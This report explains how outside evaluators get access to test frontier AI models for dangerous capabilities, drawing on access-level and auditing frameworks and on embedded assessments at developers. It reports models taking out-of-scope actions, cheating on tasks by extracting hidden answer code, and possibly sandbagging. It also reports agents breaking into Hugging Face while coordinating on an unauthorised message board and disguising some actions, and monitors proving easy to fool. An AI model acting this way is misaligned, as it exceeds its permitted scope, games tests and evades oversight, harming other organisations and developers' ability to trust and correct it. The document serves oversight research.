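# Governing Access to Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of Frontier AI Models

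## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and why access to them is disputed

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would make severe harm possible, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems on its own. Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, run these evaluations and use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Government institutes, nonprofits and specialist firms run them too, but the developer controls the model, so outsiders mostly test what the developer allows. People disagree about how much access outsiders should have and who should set the terms.

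*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods used by the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body. The quickest is a set of questions or tasks that a program grades automatically. In an agent evaluation, the model gets software tools and works through a long task by itself, often a "capture the flag" challenge in which it has to find a piece of data hidden in a target computer system. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. An uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Uplift studies probably measure the risk of misuse most directly, but they are slow and hard to design well. All of these methods are indirect tests, since nobody can responsibly have a model attempt a large-scale attack.

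### One case from question to decision

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Under the company's own policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

- it can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about), at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention; or
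- it can devise and carry out new strategies for cyberattack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

The question was whether Astra met either one. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, Astra scored 100%. Some of those vulnerabilities might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on that set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days along the way. Still, a test built on known flaws can't settle a question about unknown ones, so the last step matters most. In it, experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both. In the browser, it escaped the sandbox, which keeps web pages away from the rest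 of the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control.

OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. This conclusion took some judgement, because the threshold requires "many" critical systems and the published account describes successes against a browser and an operating system.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in early August, when OpenAI could not yet rule out the Critical level, it expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. In September OpenAI released the model because it judged its safeguards good enough, but at first it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. On the company's set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model past its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests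 and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests behind its finding and judged the safeguards.

### Who holds what

A developer has the model and most of what makes it easy to test, including versions without safeguards, earlier test results, and staff who know how to get the best performance from it. In November 2026, Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still took place inside the companies. However, a developer is not independent, because it has a financial stake in the release.

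Governments can bring legal power and classified knowledge to evaluations, but the same body doesn't always hold both. A regulator can legally demand information or access, or impose penalties. A government evaluator may have no such power but can draw on classified knowledge, for instance about hostile groups and the ways they could cause harm. In the US, this evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Its agreements with the companies also support testing in classified environments, but a company can decline to sign one.

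The main asset of outside evaluators, which are neither developers nor government bodies, is their independence. Several also have their own methods. The nonprofit METR has built tasks to measure whether models can do AI research autonomously, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology. Their independence is a matter of degree. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR has disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies because it works with unreleased models.

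### Four kinds of access

"Access" in this debate can mean access to the model, the developer's own information (how it trained the model, what its internal tests found, how its safeguards work), the test material (questions, tasks and scoring rules), or the results. People with different jobs need different combinations. The first four rows below follow *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers. The fifth comes from the Astra case, where OpenAI began disclosing the two zero-days to the software's maintainers.

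| Task | Model | Developer's information | Test material | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a developer's test | A near-identical version | Full record of the procedure | Exact prompts and scoring rules | The original scores, for comparison |
| Review a test's design | Not needed | The reasoning behind the design | Specifications and scoring rules | Not essential |
| Review the argument that a model is safe | Not needed | Extensive documents on risks and safeguards | Enough to follow the evidence | Yes |
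| Run an independent test | A representative version | Existing documentation may be enough | The evaluator's own | The evaluator produces them |
| Repair a flaw the model found | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Only the flaw itself |

Test material differs from the other things in dispute because the evaluator often owns it and the developer wants to see it. If a developer records an evaluator's questions, they can end up in the next model's training data and spoil the test, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. The AI Security Institute therefore wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests. It also accepts that a developer needs enough detail to trust a finding and act on it, but has not settled how much.

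### The case for letting outsiders in

A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result. According to the AI Security Institute, independent testing lets everyone else verify the company's claims and gives the government early warning of what is coming. A small example is the security firm Irregular's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports OpenAI's main claim, since Astra found several zero-days that another model, Sol, had missed. It also reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved and that neither model solved any in the top category.

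Outsiders may also find what the developer missed. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) put most weight on false negatives, where a dangerous capability exists but nobody detects it. Evaluators with other expertise and deeper access should catch more of these. They should also produce fewer false alarms, which developers ought to welcome, because they can rerun tests and understand the context. OpenAI's own tests had shown Astra staying within its authorised scope far more reliably than Sol. But the security vendor Socket points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests in OpenAI's longer technical document had found out-of-scope behaviour that the launch announcement left out.

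Testing a model once may not be enough, either. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. The institute cautioned that the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The institute later tested a newer version of the model, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, so an evaluator with access only to the first version would have underestimated the second.

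The remaining argument for access is public trust, and developers make it themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of the material would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see the evidence on the public's behalf and report reasoned conclusions.

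How much trust such a report deserves depends on the science and the working conditions. The AI Security Institute considers the field too young for evaluators to certify a model as safe. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to conclude much from results beyond the settings of the test, and evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Time is often short as well. SecureBio agreed to a five-day evaluation of Astra and narrowed its scope to fit, but got only four business days. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Such a rushed outside test could give a release undeserved credibility.

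### The case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses for outside assessment: confirming the developer's work, testing the same claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or extra staff that the developer lacks. The last is closer to consultancy than to oversight. The Forum says that outside assessments should complement internal processes, not replace them, and that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and for model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It also wants assessors to prove that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. Detailed documents about safeguards could help someone defeat them. Repeating a developer's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power, and few people combine skill in testing models with deep knowledge of subjects such as pathogens.

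Charnock and colleagues favour wider access, but they describe its dangers more concretely than the industry does. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its safety filters learns how to get around them, and that knowledge could leak. Some of the numerical signals that a model returns with its answers can reveal its size and architecture. A malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack, and an honest one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Access also burdens the developer's staff. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards familiar from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a dedicated liaison, can probably contain these problems. That seems plausible for documents and staff time, but it is less reassuring for a model that can itself do damage, because giving access to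 one is less like an ordinary audit.

Testing also takes time that a company racing its competitors may not want to give. The AI Security Institute plans on one to two weeks for its lightest automated round, including checks and reporting, and several weeks for its deepest.

The test itself can also go wrong. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed an incident in an exercise that covered seven models and 122 runs on simulated networks. The institute had switched on live internet access to make conditions realistic and turned off the model's cyber filters to measure its true capability. Both choices were sound, but the institute had not told the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. Developers can fairly cite this as a reason for caution about who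 tests what, though OpenAI's agents had already done worse during a cyber evaluation of the company's own models, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The risks that developers list are real, and the harder disagreement is over who should weigh them. The Frontier Model Forum leaves the timing and depth of an assessment to the developer. A leak or a late release hurts the developer directly, while much of the harm from an undetected capability would fall on other people, so developers are likely to allow less access than the public would choose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. A defender of the present arrangement could answer that a mandate written now would lock in evaluation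 methods that hardly anyone thinks are ready.

### From voluntary tests to the promises of 2026

Government testing of frontier models began in earnest in November 2023, when, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK started its evaluations. The institute's US counterpart announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as MeriTalk reported. Outside testing remained mostly a specialist concern until the summer of 2026, when the Hugging Face break-in and the first evidence about Astra's abilities came within weeks of each other and made it a public issue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites those two events as the reasons for urgent work on the company's safeguards.

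In September Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and late that month six companies signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic opened its systems to six METR staff in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI made an access deal with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported the deal alongside a California lawsuit accusing the company of putting growth ahead of safety. Critics called the new access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups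 seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

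## How much access evaluators get and what each level can reveal

Rules for outside testing are vague about how much access evaluators should get. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law, requires "appropriate" access. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, requires "sufficient" access. Charnock and colleagues wrote their January 2026 paper to make these terms concrete. They consider access to the model, information about it, and time separately, since an evaluator can have plenty of one and little of another, and then combine them into three levels, AL1 to AL3.

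### What each kind of access adds

An evaluator with no access before release can only test the commercial product as a customer, after the public already has the model. The product's safeguards hide what the model could do without them, and query limits keep samples small.

Black-box access before release can involve more than sending prompts and reading final answers. The outputs can include the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. The evaluator may also get saved versions from different stages of training, a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse, and the ability to turn classifiers on or off. Classifiers are separate filters that block dangerous prompts or answers.

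The helpful-only version is probably the most useful of these, because when a model refuses a question about a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have answered. But a high score from this version, which lacks safeguards, can overstate the danger of a product whose safeguards work, so evaluators need to test both versions to judge a release. The chain of thought helps evaluators detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on questions it could have answered correctly.

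In black-box testing, an evaluator learns only from the answers it samples, so it can miss rare dangerous ones. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some question 2% of the time. An evaluator who asks 50 times has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no dangerous answer, and would have to ask about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An evaluation may include hundreds of questions, or tasks that each run for hours, so a limit on queries can determine what it finds.

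Grey-box access eases this problem. Log-probabilities show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text, so for a multiple-choice question the evaluator can read the 2% directly. They help less with long answers, which the model could word in thousands of ways. Sampling controls let the evaluator change how the system picks the next piece of text, which can bring out answers that are rare under the default settings.

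Fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples the evaluator chooses, can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't. It matters most for models that users can modify themselves, because it lets the evaluator test what a determined user could build. But it can create a false alarm if the examples teach the model the ability the evaluator wanted to detect.

With white-box access, evaluators can see and change a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text. They can train a probe, a small program that looks for patterns in the activations, or alter the activations to provoke behaviour that no prompt has produced. They also get gradients, which show how small changes would alter the output, and can choose their own fine-tuning goal. Charnock and colleagues argue that some flaws, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), are very hard to find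 from outside, even for someone who has the whole training dataset. Evaluators can run many white-box tests remotely or on site while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers.

Developers can also share information in varying detail. A developer can make yes-or-no statements about its own test results, for instance that it knows of nothing that contradicts the evaluator's findings. It can also describe its methods, sample sizes and margins of error, or provide full reports and transcripts. Transcripts help an evaluator tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or from weak testing. Developers can likewise provide anything from a bare list to full detail on the training data, the settings in which the model will run, and the safeguards.

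Evaluators given three weeks or less mostly rely on tests they already have and seldom get to design new ones or rerun those that failed. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. A long window causes delay, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, in which case the findings describe a version that nobody will use.

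### The three access levels

Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, chain of thought and filters that can be switched off | Adds fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom fine-tuning goals and direct access to the filters |
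| Information | Topics in and out of the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, design and performance of filters | Adds tool and sampling settings and detailed test methods | Adds a breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

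Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators at AL1 to find mostly obvious problems, partly because they lack the time to rerun tests or design their own. Yet AL1 has the same minimum of 20 business days as AL2, and elsewhere in the paper they treat that period as long enough to do both. As written, the two levels therefore differ in the tools and documents an evaluator gets, but not in the minimum time. A week of testing falls short of the minimum for even AL1, the lowest level.

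The paper also matches its levels to the EU Code's three standards of "appropriate" practice. AL1 corresponds to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art", and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. The paper justifies AL1's place on the grounds that developers commonly give black-box access before release, and that the Code already requires access to the least-safeguarded versions for monitoring after release. For AL2, it cites separate occasions on which developers have allowed fine-tuning, shown log-probabilities or let government institutes examine their filters. AL3 counts as going beyond the state of the art because, at the time of writing, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

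The paper presents this matching as an interpretation based on public information about access, and warns that meeting "best practice" or "the state of the art" may not be enough to comply with the Code. Tying levels to what companies already do is also a weakness, because if developers as a group gave evaluators less access, the accepted standard would fall, and the legal minimum might fall too.

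### One biology question at all three levels

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help a biology graduate work out why a sensitive laboratory procedure had failed. The evaluator has 200 private multiple-choice questions on such problems, and specialists answer 55% of them correctly. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

At AL1, the release version refuses almost everything. The helpful-only version, with the filters off, gets 45% right, and its chain of thought contains no sign of deliberate failure. The developer says it kept certain research papers out of the training data, which would explain why the model scored below specialists. The evaluator can report that the model scored below specialists with the prompts it tried, but it can't tell whether a better method would have raised the score. It also has to take the developer's statement about the training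 data on trust.

At AL2, the evaluator reads the log-probabilities and finds that on many of the questions the model got wrong, it rated the right answer almost as likely as the one it gave. The evaluator then fine-tunes the model on ordinary biology problems, and the score rises to 60%. This suggests that the AL1 test missed a dangerous capability. The higher score could still be a false alarm if the ordinary problems overlapped with the test, so the evaluator has to check its training examples. The filters' responses also show how many of the 200 questions would get through in the released product, which may be few.

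AL3 lets the evaluator test the remaining explanations. A probe may show whether the original model represented the right answer internally while giving a wrong one, which would suggest sandbagging. A search of the training data may find near-copies of the questions, in which case the score partly measures memorization. The developer's full reports show whether its own staff got better results from the model. Direct access to the filters lets the evaluator look for ways around them.

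Even with full access to a model's activations, evaluators cannot tell whether a graduate advised by the model would succeed in a laboratory. They need an uplift study to find out.

### What published evaluations show

The evidence that white-box methods find more comes mainly from openly available models. Charnock and colleagues cite several experiments in which these methods uncovered harmful behaviour or sandbagging that prompting had missed. For closed models, the most useful record is METR's, because METR usually states what a developer gave it and what it couldn't conclude. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations up to September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with developers.

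In these reports, short testing periods mainly reduce confidence in the results. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's warning about its tests of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which were relatively short and used simple agent scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). METR expected more effort to produce higher scores, so its results were closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of what the models could do. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, whose outside testers had only days with that model.

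Access to a model's reasoning has a clearer effect. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's chains of thought. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not holding back on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. The first finding made it less likely that the evaluation had missed a dangerous ability. Detecting the cheating also kept METR from overstating the danger, since a model that cheats on a task seems to have an ability it may not have.

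How much cheating can distort a result depends on the model, and the range is wide. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes if cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes if it counted as success. For GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later, METR (2026) got these results from the same model on the same set of tasks:

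| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An evaluator who noticed none of the cheating would have reported a time horizon more than 20 times as long as METR's standard method gives. METR had access to the raw chain of thought and a version of the model without guardrails, but its figures don't show how much either one helped. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

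Although its own test gave no usable answer, METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on statements from OpenAI that METR had not verified and assumed were true. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that it had not trained the model in a way that directly pushed it to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. If one of these statements were false, METR's estimate of the model's time horizon could be too low, and METR might have no way of noticing. The report did not cover misuse, biological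 weapons or the model's alignment. METR also suggested that a convincing assessment of whether a model could sabotage its own developer might need much deeper collaboration.

Documents reveal a different sort of error. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. METR also pointed to minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's argument in that case relied substantially on internal test suites and monitoring, so an outsider could not have checked it with access to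 the model alone, even if that access was excellent.

None of these evaluations compared results on the same test with and without a particular kind of access, so none directly measured the difference that access makes. They still give good reason to think that reading a model's reasoning changes results. The argument for white-box methods on closed models is weaker because it assumes that what worked on open models will also work on closed ones.

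### What assurance levels grade

An evaluator can have every tool in AL3 and still learn little about the company that made the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about the company, and so how much the auditor must still take on trust.

| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
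|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; one system, mostly black-box | Most of the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least; grey-box, internal records, staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box, any system or decision | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
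| AAL-4 | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | That no wholly unknown method of evasion exists | Several million dollars a year |

The two scales have similar names but don't line up. AAL-1 typically includes logits (the raw scores behind log-probabilities), which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box. More importantly, an evaluator with AL3 access to a single model might reach only a low assurance level, because the company may be using a more dangerous model internally.

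Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from a sound test of one part. It can also happen when a company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so the finding no longer describes the product. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may comply when software splits the work into small steps. A company can also protect its public service well but guard the weights poorly, so a thief who steals them gets the model without any of the safeguards the evaluator tested.

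The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026, given investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets. It said the two upper levels might become feasible during 2027 if serious funding came soon.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This guards against testing only the public models. In its June progress report, METR (2026) called such periodic assessments of a company much more promising for misalignment risks than testing a single model at its release. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives one reason. If future models show less misbehaviour, they may have improved, or they may have learned to evade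 the developer's monitoring. METR considers it impossible to tell which through traditional pre-release testing, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

### Whether deeper access is always better

Deeper access costs more. Brundage and colleagues give the cost estimates in the table with "very high uncertainty". They expect automation to reduce costs, though auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise.

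Evaluators also need the skills and time to use the access they get. A team of biologists can do little with activations unless someone can interpret them, and an evaluator with only four days can make little use of a thick file of internal reports. Charnock and colleagues also make the point about time. They suggest that a company that can't offer more days could partly compensate by providing log-probabilities, which give firmer results from fewer samples. But they don't think one kind of access can fully replace another.

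The returns from greater access can also fall off quickly. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the interface lacked a setting for generating several responses at once, so each step used more tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. METR raised its budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had used, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the main obstacles were the cheating and a set of tasks that could not reliably measure very long time horizons, a limitation that access to gradients would not have fixed.

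Deeper access is not always worth the money and time, but there is a stronger case that developers should be prepared to grant it, because it is hard to know in advance which tool an evaluation will need. Charnock and colleagues would reserve AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, but the evaluation is supposed to determine whether a model is low-risk. If the developer decides this beforehand, a model whose risk it has underestimated gets the shallowest test.

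A sensible approach is to begin with black-box tests and get deeper access when a result comes close to a danger threshold or looks suspicious. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope of their work as problems emerge, which would allow this. The contract would have to grant that freedom before testing starts, and evaluators would need more than a week of access to have time for a second round.

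## Evaluators working inside the developer

Some risks depend on how a developer uses and supervises its models, and no amount of access to a model will reveal them. For example, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. An evaluator who tested OpenAI's models shortly before release would never have seen it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also points to a gap in supervision. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic escaped its internal monitoring, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on the cyber evaluations where the attack began.

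In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-level access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. They can test the monitoring and security systems the company actually runs. A developer could build a copy of these systems for remote evaluators, but the evaluators would struggle to check that it matched the original, which changes whenever staff add a tool or give a model a new permission. Embedded evaluators can also question the people who built the systems, read incident logs and examine models the company uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, for instance if a misaligned model tampered with its successor.

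Evaluators could in principle do much of this over a video call and a secure connection. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could have employee-like access remotely, and describe deeper access as the main benefit. Working on site makes that access easier to grant, because the developer doesn't have to send credentials over the internet, and evaluators can get follow-up questions answered faster. If an incident occurs, evaluators who already know the systems and have signed the agreements can start work at once.

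### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR ran the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. According to METR (2026), its staff member David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its own AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and made staff available to answer questions.

He found several new vulnerabilities. Some agent activity escaped monitoring altogether, and the monitors were easy to fool. METR called one flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that a remote tester would have missed it. Anthropic fixed one bug within 24 hours of learning of it and had patched some others by the time METR published. METR judged that none of the flaws severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage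 by Claude Opus 4.6.

The pilot was small, and Rein tested only part of the monitoring. METR's public report mentions no test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, and no formal route for taking a concern further if Anthropic had refused to fix something. The two organisations had only tentative plans for a follow-up.

### Six days at OpenAI

The second case was an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. On 29 July OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood Research on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there over almost three weeks.

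The extra days gave the researchers much more evidence. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in their draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They also received the contents of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

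They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used the board to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored more than to steal the answers. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised some of their actions.

The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either, so giving the investigators the same access as employees would not have helped. They could read what the agents had done, but they couldn't rerun the episode with a different instruction to see what would change. Locking a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but it removes the best evidence about why the attack happened. Developers and evaluators would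 need to agree before an incident on some controlled way of using such a model afterwards.

The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure data and had to request each dataset. They estimated that they had data on a little over 90% of the relevant agent activity. Because there was so much data, they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and did not notice some of these agents' errors for a while. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The published report therefore carefully documents what the investigated agents did but leaves open whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

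OpenAI later allowed a test of its monitoring too. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for catching misaligned agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders have now found flaws in the internal monitoring of two leading developers, in three weeks or less each time. Neither exercise had a comparison group, so it is hard to know whether the companies' own testers would have found the same flaws with the same time and freedom.

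### What evaluators would examine

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators start with the risks of internal use, and highlight monitoring, security controls and alignment. They discuss dangerous-capability tests only in their appendix, where they suggest that working on site could give evaluators deeper access to unreleased models, under tighter security, for tests related to cyberattacks or biological misuse.

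For monitoring, evaluators would check how much agent activity the monitors cover, how often they catch harmful behaviour, and whether someone reviews alarms in time to act on them. Strong monitors are expensive to run on everything, so developers often use cheaper ones widely and save the strong ones for activity that looks risky. A mistake in the sorting rule can let risky activity miss the strong monitors. Detection also depends on what the monitor can see. In separate METR research, giving monitors access to an agent's reasoning raised the average share of bad behaviour they caught from 52% to 80%. The pilot at Anthropic showed that outsiders can do this kind of work, but the findings go out of date quickly because developers change their monitoring all the time.

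Security controls are meant to contain an agent when monitoring fails. Evaluators would try to get agents out of the sealed-off environments the developer actually uses, and check that each agent has only the tools, passwords and computing power its task requires. The case for an outside check is strong, because during 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all got into other organisations' systems after containment failed during testing. But these tests would expose some of the most sensitive parts of a developer's infrastructure, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no case where they had been tried.

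Embedded evaluators could test alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended) on versions saved during training, which may show problems that are no longer visible in the finished model. For example, during one phase of training OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Evaluators would need to see valuable training methods and have expertise close to that of the developer's senior researchers. An easier first step would be for outsiders to write the tests and the developer to run them on its own saved versions, but the outsiders would have to trust the developer to run them properly.

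### How they would gather evidence

Direct access to systems provides the strongest evidence because evaluators can see for themselves whether a safeguard works, both alone and in combination with the others. It can also disrupt the company. An attack on a live monitor may set off false alarms, so the developer might label the evaluators' traffic, which takes extra coordination.

Staff can explain how work is done in practice and where they see weaknesses. Evaluators can check the official account against what different employees tell them, which makes it harder for a company to leave something out. Some employees may tell them about concerns they have not raised with management. Others may speak more carefully around evaluators, or move sensitive conversations to places the evaluators cannot access.

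Documents let evaluators check the company's claims, for example whether a reported catch rate came from a test with weak attacks. Lawyers may object to sharing them, because a court can sometimes order an outsider to hand over what it holds. A US federal court made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues think most assessments will need all three kinds of evidence.

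### How long to stay and when to come

The length and timing of an assessment affect how much evaluators can learn and how much the company can prepare for them.

| Option | How it works | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed duration | Ends on an agreed date | Both sides can plan staff and access | Evaluators may run out of time on unexpected findings |
| Flexible duration | Ends when evaluators meet agreed criteria | Time to rerun tests and follow new leads | Unpredictable costs, and possible disputes over when to stop |
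| Continuous | Evaluators stay for the long term | No gaps, and evaluators can check that repairs last | Needs the most staff, and evaluators may grow too close to the company |
| Ad hoc timing | Takes place when both sides want it | Easy to arrange for a first trial | The developer may invite evaluators only when it expects good news |
| Periodic timing | Follows a schedule, such as every three months | Evaluators can compare results over time | The developer can prepare, and big changes may fall between visits |
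| Event-based timing | Follows an agreed trigger, such as an incident or a jump in capability | Directs scarce evaluators to where risk has changed | Relies on the developer to report the trigger, sometimes after the harm |
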